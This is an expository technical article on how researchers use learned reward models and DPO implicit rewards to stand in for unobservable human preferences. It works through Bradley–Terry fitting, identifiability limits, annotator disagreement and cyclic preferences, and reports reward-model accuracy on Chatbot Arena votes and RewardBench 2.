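# Using learned reward models in place of unobservable human preferences to evaluate preference data

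## Why human reward cannot be observed and what replaces it

Each entry in a preference dataset, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers train language models on these pairs so that the models write more of what people prefer. Researchers also study the pairs to learn how many labels are wrong, which pairs are worth training on, and which training method makes the best use of them. To answer these questions, they would need to know how good each response is to the people who judge it, but no dataset records this. They instead score the responses with something they can compute, usually a second model trained on earlier choices, or a number derived from the language model's own probabilities.

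The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells them to practise the slides, sleep and stop worrying. The other acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a quick run-through, one or two main points, and rest. Suppose an annotator marks the warmer reply as chosen.

A preference label doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. The label is the same whether the annotator found the blunt reply almost as good or found it insulting. Some annotation forms do ask for the strength of a preference. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced the answers to a binary signal before they trained a reward model on them. A single label also doesn't show whether other people would agree, and someone who likes brisk advice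 might well pick the blunt reply. Nor does it show whether the annotator made a mistake. With a reply to a nervous speaker, it is hard even to say what a mistake would be, but mistakes are easier to identify with factual prompts. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a pair from an existing training set in which the rejected response is the correct answer. Even a correct label only ranks the two responses, so when both are wrong, the annotator picks the less wrong one.

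### The latent reward and the Bradley–Terry model

Researchers assume that an unobserved score, the latent reward r*(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, generates people's choices between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduce it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a reward "which we do not have access to". Most later researchers use the same symbol and also acknowledge that they cannot access the reward.

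The idea predates its use on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and treated the reward as a latent factor that explained the answers. Most of their tasks had a true score, which they hid from the learning system, so they could check afterwards how much of it the system had earned. Nobody had written such a score for a simulated robot's backflip, so they could only watch the result and judge it. Written answers to open questions also lack such a score, so people can only read and judge them.

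The human reward r* may not exist as a number. Lambert stresses that preferences drift, that people's judgments may shift as they label many examples in a row, and that the way a screen displays the options influences the choice. "Unobservable" could therefore mean either that people have a stable score nobody can read, or that r* is only a convenient summary of behaviour that no single score governs. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but a good fit supports different conclusions about people.

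To connect the latent reward to choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of choosing response A over response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Just as the weaker player sometimes wins, under the model people choose the lower-reward response in 12% of comparisons when the gap is 2. A label that goes against the latent reward is therefore not necessarily an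 accidental error.

Annotators sometimes make mistakes even when the reward gap is large, but the plain formula predicts that their error rate falls toward zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. With a gap of 2, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option is then 84% instead of 88%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

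Researchers use the model more because it is convenient than because it is established. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents it as deliberately minimal and does not claim that human values are scalar or logistic. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) warns that the assumption can be limiting but still uses it to simulate human preferences, which is fairly typical.

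### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a model that gives each prompt and response a numerical score after training on comparisons. Developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, r(x, y). For every pair in the training data they then compute a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and adjust the model to make the average loss small. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the recorded choice when the model's own scores take the place of r*. In effect this is logistic regression on score differences.

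If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected response scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13. Training pushes the scores apart about seven times as strongly in the last case as in the first, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly dominate its learning.

The labels record which reply annotators preferred but not by how much, so the sizes of the gaps between fitted scores come from how often annotators choose one kind of reply over another. If they choose the warmer kind in 88 of 100 comparisons that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when the model sets the gap at about 2. If they choose it in 73, the best gap is about 1. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose a reply rather than how much better it is, and a slight advantage that everybody notices can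 produce as large a gap as an important one.

The model's score for any one pair also depends on what it has learned from the others. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, where the annotator prefers the cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not show how much caution counted against brevity, or how the same annotator would compare two longer answers. The reward model must still use some weighting, and it applies that weighting to responses no annotator has seen.

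### The reward implied by a language model's own probabilities

The other common substitute needs no separate reward model. It falls out of the mathematics of the next training step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers take a language model, called the policy, and train it to produce responses with high reward, while a penalty holds it close to a fixed starting point, the reference model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's. For each prompt, training seeks the policy that maximises the average, over its own responses, of

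r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence. Without a penalty, the policy would move toward texts unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward:

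π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the solution π_r back into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_r. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_r, so no policy does better than π_r.

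Rafailov and colleagues read this solution backwards. Instead of asking which policy a reward leads to, they ask which reward a policy must have come from. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute, since any language model can supply the probability of a given text. The second is the obstacle, because Z(x) runs over every text that the model could possibly write. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two responses to the same prompt it cancels. Apply the formula to the latent reward r* and to π*, the policy that would be optimal for it, and the result is

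r*(x, chosen) − r*(x, rejected) = β log( π*(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π*(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ).

The policy's implicit reward for a response is the scaled log-ratio β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The implicit margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response. At the optimum, the implicit margin equals the latent reward margin.

In a toy case, a prompt has only two possible responses, with latent rewards of 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the implicit rewards are log(0.88 / 0.5), about 0.57, and log(0.12 / 0.5), about −1.43. Neither number matches its latent reward, because both are missing the term β log Z(x), here 1.43. Their difference is 2, the same as the difference between the latent rewards. An implicit reward is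 therefore informative only in comparison with that of another response to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this result, puts the policy under training in the place of π* and applies the same logistic loss as before, now to the implicit margin:

loss = −log σ(implicit margin).

The developer trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model or newly sampled responses. The trained policy can also score responses, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

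The equality holds at the optimum, meaning for a policy that has fully maximised the latent reward under the penalty. A real policy is trained on a finite number of pairs, most of them labelled once, and if nothing in the data contradicts a label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Zhao notes that DPO can keep widening margins like this when the labels are nearly separable, in which case the margin reflects how long training ran as well as how strong people's preferences were. One can also compute the log-ratio for any two language models that give probabilities to the same text, even if they are far from the optimum for any reward.

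### What the substitutes are for

Both scores are proxies, meaning computable stand-ins for the latent reward. A reward model gives the explicit margin of a pair, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A policy and its reference model give the implicit margin. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists policy optimisation, reranking, filtering and automated evaluation among the uses of reward models. Researchers who study preference data use them to check labels, select pairs and score trained models.

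To check labels, a researcher scores both responses in every pair with the proxy and computes the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. A disagreement suggests that the label is wrong, but the proxy may be wrong instead, or there may be no error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the latent reward would disagree with 12% of the labels on pairs whose rewards differ by 2.

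Huang and colleagues describe two ways that researchers select preference pairs by margin size. Some keep pairs with a large absolute explicit margin, where the reward model scores one response much higher than the other. Others keep pairs with a small absolute implicit margin, where the policy does not yet separate the two responses. One rule can keep a pair that the other discards. Huang and colleagues start from the equality of margins, replace the inaccessible r* with a reward model, and derive a combined measure called alignment potential, which is the absolute explicit margin minus the absolute implicit margin.

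To score trained models, researchers have several policies answer the same prompts and compare the scores a reward model gives their answers. The reward model replaces the human audience, and the comparison uses no labels.

Evaluating preference data with a learned reward model is somewhat circular, because preference labels are also used to test the reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) observes that the main test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model ranks the preferred response first, and that a main reason for the test's popularity is that it requires only preference labels, not the true reward. The evaluation can still be informative if the labels used to test the model and the labels it evaluates come from different people and different prompts, but it is much less informative when neither set comes from people. According to Lambert, most popular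 datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model has rated the responses. In the wrongly labelled pair that Huang and colleagues show, the label came from a reward model.

### Why researchers do not simply ask people

The first reason is the cost of human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, they needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Judging two long written answers takes longer. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A label from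 a judge model, a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, costs less than one cent. For 50,000 pairs, human labels would therefore cost at least 50,000 dollars, and perhaps ten times as much, while the judge model's labels would cost less than 500 dollars.

Labeling costs also recur. Comparing two training methods requires evaluating responses that did not exist before the experiment, so old labels are of no use. Changing a setting produces new responses, which also need labels.

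Collecting human preferences is also slow. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries and the first weeks spent on calibration. Buyers must reserve annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) treats the time and labour of collection as the main bottleneck in building good reward models, and proposes synthesising extra preference pairs in the language model's representation space, without generating new text.

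The last reason for using a reward model is that it makes experiments repeatable. Annotators, instructions and interfaces change between rounds of labelling, and so do the preferences of the annotators who stay, if Lambert is right about drift. This makes it hard to compare two methods that different people judged in different months. A reward model with fixed weights gives the same response the same score every time, though that score can be wrong in the same way each time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. The reasoning seems to apply to reward models too. Disagreement among annotators tends to average out over a large dataset, but a reward model that has learned to mistake length for quality, one of Zhao's examples, will consistently favour the longer answer, and adding more pairs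 will not correct the error.

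## What comparison data can and cannot reveal about the latent reward

Even if researchers knew exactly how often people choose each response over every other, they could not work out r* from this alone, because many rewards would produce the same choices. Statisticians call this partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards several kinds of data leave open. By its criterion, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A metric that needs only the sign of a margin can therefore tolerate more ambiguity than one that needs its size.

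### Shifts, units and noise

Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no choice probability, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. This is the simplest ambiguity in the latent reward, and DPO relies on it. A reward model may score an answer about tax law at 7 and a poem at 3, but its training comparisons contain no evidence that the answer is better than the poem. The ambiguity does not affect margins between responses to the same prompt or comparisons of two policies' average scores on the same prompts, but it does affect a filter that keeps every response with a score above 5.

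The size of a margin raises a further problem, because it depends on how noisy people's choices are. With the noise written out, the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(A over B) = σ( (r*(x, A) − r*(x, B)) / s ),

where a larger s makes choices more random. The usual version sets s to 1. This amounts to choosing a unit, since doubling every reward and doubling s gives the same probabilities. The same ratio appears in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training against a proxy, where the bound for noisy labels depends on the noise scale relative to the variation in the true rewards.

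Reward margins on different prompts share a unit only if choices are equally noisy on every prompt. Suppose annotators compare two short factual answers with a latent margin of 2 and noise scale s = 1, and two long essays, which are harder to compare, with a latent margin of 4 and s = 4. They choose the better factual answer 88% of the time and the better essay 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices has margins of 2 and 1, so a metric that ranks pairs by margin puts them in the wrong order. More labels would not help, because dividing each prompt's latent rewards by its s gives another reward, with equal noise everywhere, that predicts exactly the same choices.

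Noise that varies between annotators is easier to detect, provided the dataset records something about who gave each label. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses one reward function for all annotators and multiplies the reward margin by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age or gender. If one group chooses the higher-reward response more reliably than another on the same kinds of pairs, the model can give that group a larger factor. The researchers still have to fix part of the factor in advance, because doubling every factor and halving every reward would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

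Careless labeling distorts margins differently. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that annotators label some pairs at random. If one label in five is a coin flip, a true margin of 1 becomes a fitted margin of 0.78, and a preference that everyone shares gets a fitted margin of only 2.2. Large margins shrink far more than small ones, so rescaling cannot undo the distortion.

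The reward margins inferred from choice rates depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that different noise assumptions also lead to different training objectives. Under the logistic function, choice rates of 88% and 98% correspond to margins of about 2 and 4. If the noise followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the margins would be about 1.2 and 2.1. The second margin is larger in both cases, but it is twice the first only under the logistic assumption.

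### Unanimous labels

Without noise, the data would contain even less information about the size of reward differences. If people always chose the response with the higher reward, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses would lead to the same labels as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy Bradley–Terry comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones, because how often people choose the lower-reward response depends on the gap between the two rewards. They add that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which the same pair comes up many times.

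Real datasets seldom repeat a pair, so most pairs have a single label, which is trivially unanimous. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so something other than the labels must stop the growth. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With two responses and the same unanimous labels, weakening this regularisation raises the margin from about 2.1 at λ = 0.1 to 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001.

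A neural network also learns from other pairs. If pairs that it treats as similar have conflicting labels, those labels keep its margins small, unless the network is large enough to fit each label separately.

Collecting several labels per pair helps less than one might expect, because a panel of five can be unanimous at very different margins. If 80% of people prefer a response, the margin is 1.4, and all five annotators will choose it about a third of the time. If 99% prefer it, the margin is 4.6, and all five will choose it 95% of the time.

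### When people disagree

So far there has been one reward behind everybody's choices. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators have a margin of +2 in favour of the first response and 40% have a margin of −4. The first group chooses the first response 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so its overall share is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536, or about 54%.

Suppose 60% of people favour the first response by a reward margin of 2, and the other 40% favour the second by a margin of 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins about 53.6% of comparisons. The reward model that best fits this share has a margin of log(0.536 / 0.464), about +0.14, but the average margin in the population is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. The fitted model therefore favours the first response, although the second has the higher average reward.

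The average margin and the fitted margin have different signs because choice rates reflect the strength of a preference only up to a point. People with a margin of −4 already reject the first response 98% of the time. If their margin were −40, the average margin would drop to −14.8, but the fitted margin would only fall from 0.14 to 0.11.

A population in which everyone has a margin of 0.14 would produce the same 54%. If each annotator labels one pair anonymously, researchers cannot distinguish general indifference from a sharp split. Any selection rule based on the absolute explicit margin would therefore discard both kinds of pair as uninformative.

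Siththaranjan and colleagues give a general account of such cases. They call anything that influences the choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a passing mood. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here means the average probability that people choose a response over the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can assign any scores. The ranking follows because, leaving the penalty aside, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate.

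The ranking therefore depends on which other responses were in the comparisons. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, so a model fitted to those comparisons alone would put A first. But A also beats C only 60% of the time, whereas B always beats C, so the average win rates are 60% for A and 70% for B. If annotators compare all the pairs equally often, the best-fitting model scores B about 0.3 above A and predicts that 42% of people choose A over B. A researcher who used this model to check the labels on A and B would find that most of them contradict its prediction, even though they match what the majority wants.

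Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information helps a few students greatly and slightly inconveniences the rest, so its average value is high, but its Borda count is low. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

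### Modelling the variance of reward

One approach is to give each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 4%.

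They then trained a model that estimates a mean and a variance for each response, and computed the share of the total variation in reward that came from the responses rather than from hidden context. That share was 89% in the helpfulness half, 77% in the harmlessness half and 53% in the combined data. The mixing of the two objectives was therefore detectable, although the model had no information about which one applied to each pair. The percentages depend on the method, however, and a second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values, gave 63%, 53% and 41%.

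Later work has examined what such variances mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study the version in which the reward of each response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of choosing the first response is then

P = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. Multiplying all the means and all the standard deviations by the same positive number leaves this unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. The authors conclude that comparisons alone cannot fix either the level of the rewards or the common scale of means and spreads.

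They propose also asking, for some responses, whether the reward exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, which sorts the responses into bad, normal and good. These two thresholds are enough to identify both the mean and the standard deviation of a response's reward. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds 0 in 84% of judgments and 1 in 50%, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If another exceeds 0 in 69% of judgments and 1 in 50%, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. People like the two responses equally on average but disagree more about the second.

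Fang and colleagues report that their method produces better reward models and policies than the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences. But the anchor labels came from external reward models and language-model judges. The proof assumes that the anchors and the choices reflect the same random human reward, whereas a reward model's score, cut at two thresholds, always puts a given response in the same category. The improvements suggest that anchors help the model predict choices, but testing whether the estimated variance measures how much people disagree would take human anchor labels.

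### Cyclic preferences

Some patterns of choice fit no scalar reward. For example, three equally large groups might rank three responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each group is consistent, but overall two thirds of people choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions to show why the Bradley–Terry formula fails. Under the formula, a two-thirds share requires a reward margin of log 2, about 0.69, so the three margins around the cycle must add up to 2.08. For any scalar reward they add up to zero, because each response's score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

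Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair exactly when there is no such cycle. Under a standard random model of people's rankings, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. We cannot infer from this how common cycles are among the few responses that a dataset contains for each prompt, or how much accuracy a reward model loses because of them. Cycles cannot appear in a dataset with only two responses per prompt. Even when there is no cycle, the standard loss can fail to select a reward that matches every majority. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, a reward that puts A first, B second and C third would match them all, but the standard loss selects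 a different one.

Dong and colleagues study how preference cycles interact with the level of detail in a reward model's internal representation of responses. A coarse representation loses information by treating different responses as the same, while a finer one separates them and can expose conflicts that no scalar reward fits. On joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, adding dimensions reduced the loss from merging responses but increased the loss from conflicts, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The rise in the total beyond that point probably has a further cause, such as imperfect fitting, because a model with the finer representation could always reproduce the coarser one's scores.

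*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general preference model that replaces each response's single score with a vector and calculates a preference score for each pair from the two vectors. In two dimensions, with vectors (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the score of A over B is a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Swapping the responses reverses the sign. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, give a perfect cycle. Fixing the second coordinate of every vector at 1 gives a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry margin. The paper reports near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing, and better results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Such a model could replace the explicit margin of a pair, but it does not score individual responses, so it cannot directly produce an average score for a policy. It also still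 describes the pooled choices, which hide the split between +2 and −4.

### Regret instead of reward

People may also base their choices on something other than the reward of what they see. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model assumed that annotators preferred the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. When actions have predictable outcomes, the regret of a clip is

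V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on.

One example compares two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1, and that the first driver could have avoided any damage while the second could not have avoided the scrape. The first clip then has the higher sum of rewards (0 versus −1), but the second has the lower regret (0 versus 100). Most people would probably prefer the second clip.

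Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, whereas choices based on summed reward sometimes do not, for instance when they contain no noise. Regret also predicted people's actual choices better than summed reward did in a simple grid-world task. However, the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they lack expertise.

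The proposal changes little for two complete answers to one prompt, because the two models coincide when outcomes are predictable and both segments begin at the same point and end the task. The models can differ for a reply in the middle of a conversation. A clarifying question has little value in itself but may lead to a better answer, and an annotator who prefers it is judging how the conversation will continue. A reward model trained on such labels estimates how promising a reply is. These estimates are useful for ranking replies, but adding them up over a conversation could count the same expected benefit several times.

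### When a single score is enough

A scalar can usefully summarize choices even when it does not fit them exactly. The average margin is not obviously a better standard. The −0.4 in the earlier example assumes that the two groups' margins are in the same unit, but each margin is relative to that group's own noise. The minority's −4 could mean that they dislike the first response twice as strongly as the majority likes it, or only that they choose twice as consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits those people's influence, and its meaning is clear as long as one knows which people and responses the comparisons included.

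The other requirements depend on how the reward model is used. Checking labels requires only the sign of each margin, so unequal noise across prompts is not a problem. But the pooled choices must follow the Bradley–Terry formula closely enough for the signs to match the majority preference. The reward model's training data should also contain alternatives similar to those in the dataset under study.

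Reading the scores as a ranking by average reward requires a stronger condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition is plausible for two similar explanations of a recipe, but it fails for the Pell Grant information because the value of that information varies with income far more than the value of the alternative does.

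Selecting pairs by the size of their margins requires the most assumptions. The noise and the mix of opinions must be similar across prompts, and the margins must depend more on how often people chose each kind of response than on the regularisation. Even then, the order of the margins is more reliable than their ratios, which change with the assumed shape of the noise.

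## How well reward models predict human choices

The most direct test of a reward model is how often it agrees with people's choices on pairs they have judged. Researchers usually call this rate accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

### Accuracy on human votes

Some of the most recent figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *DualEval* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) used such votes to test two reward models. One, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is public. LM Arena, the organisation behind the website, built the other for its own use and trained it on more than five million human preference pairs.

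| Prompts | Pairs | Public model | LM Arena's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Maths | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert questions | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Over all 891 pairs, the public model is right 62% of the time and LM Arena's model 75%.

The samples are small enough for chance to matter. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p) / n), so for the public model on coding it is

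√(0.573 × 0.427 / 195) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 64%, so on coding prompts the public model may be hardly better than a coin flip. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 17-point gap between the two models, though. The gap is nearly three standard errors even on the least favourable assumption about which pairs each model got wrong.

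Li and colleagues left out ties, so the figures cover only pairs in which the visitor had a favourite. Datasets in which annotators must choose also contain close calls, and accuracy on those is probably lower. LM Arena's model is larger and was trained on a great deal of data, but that data probably included votes from the same kind of visitor as the test votes. A researcher who used the model to score labels from paid annotators could not assume 74% accuracy.

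### How often people agree with each other

No proxy can reach 100% accuracy on labels from single annotators, because people do not all choose alike. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, annotators compared two responses to each of 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced the public model's family, people relabelled a set of human-verified pairs without help from language models. The new labels matched the original ones for 81% of objective preferences and 76% of subjective ones.

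These rates limit the accuracy of any proxy, but the limit is not simply 80%. Suppose that on every pair a share p of people choose the more popular response. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose two people comparing the same pair of responses agree 80% of the time. If the same share of people prefers the more popular response on every pair, that share is about 89%, so a proxy that always picks the popular response is right about 89% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 40%, they still agree 80% of the time, but no proxy can be right more than 80% of the time because it can only guess on the split pairs. These two cases are the extremes, so the best possible accuracy lies between 80% and 89%.

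In *TaP*, language models agreed with human annotators up to 90% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other. The same arithmetic explains this result. A judge model that has learned the popular choice will agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, even without information about individual annotators. The language models also agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but this could result from shared tendencies as easily as from shared accuracy.

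Disagreement among people explains only part of the public model's poor result. If 89% of people prefer the popular response in every pair (p = 0.89), a reward model with 74% accuracy picks that response about 81% of the time, and one with 57% accuracy picks it only 59% of the time. This correction is rough because the agreement rates come from other people and prompts, and because dropping ties probably removes many evenly split pairs from the Arena votes.

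Collecting more labels per pair raises the best possible accuracy only where most people prefer the same option. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raises it from 89% to 96% in the uniform case. In the other case it stays at 80%, because the majority of three is still a coin flip when people are evenly divided.

### Tests with known answers

Another way to deal with disagreement is to use prompts for which one answer is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and is counted as correct only if it scores the good one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

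The labels come from different checks for each type of prompt, not from preference votes. For factual questions, two language models must independently agree on whether a response is accurate. A program checks whether responses follow instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For maths, Malik and colleagues first took the most common answer as correct, then checked every item by hand. For safety, they used rubrics and human annotation. To test whether a reward model notices off-topic answers, they produced such answers by giving language models slightly altered versions of the prompts.

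The sixth category covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that scored red at 5, green at 1 and a wrong answer at 0 would rank both colors above the wrong answer, but the gap between the two colors would be much larger than the gap between green and the wrong answer. Few other tests of reward models measure the size of these margins.

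Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public model that reached 62% on Arena votes, scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, the sixth-highest result that Malik and colleagues list. The two results are compatible because most of the bad responses in RewardBench 2 contain an error, break an instruction or miss the point, whereas Arena visitors often compare two competent answers that differ in emphasis or presentation. The RewardBench 2 score is therefore more useful to a researcher looking for factual mistakes in a preference dataset, and the Arena result to one predicting what users like.

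### Does accuracy predict results?

Researchers use reward models mainly to improve the output of language models, so a test of a reward model is most useful if it predicts how much the output will improve. The two main uses are best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Two studies from 2024 raised the question of whether pairwise accuracy predicts success in either use.

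Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, came closest to answering this question with human judgments. They first measured reward models' accuracy on 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, where the best model reached 66.6%. They then had nine reward models each score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama with DPO on each of the nine resulting preference datasets.

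The nine trained models went onto Chatbot Arena alongside three untrained ones, and visitors cast 12,190 votes. The best of the nine scored 1216, against 1178 for the original Llama. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means people prefer the trained model's answer about 55% of the time. Four scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Training on a reward model's choices therefore did not reliably produce a model that people liked better.

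Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the final ranking. Frick and colleagues reported an overall correlation of 0.77 between their tests and the outcome. With only nine models, however, the 95% interval around such a correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared many measures before finding the best ones. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 chatbots in the voting data had almost no correlation with the outcome.

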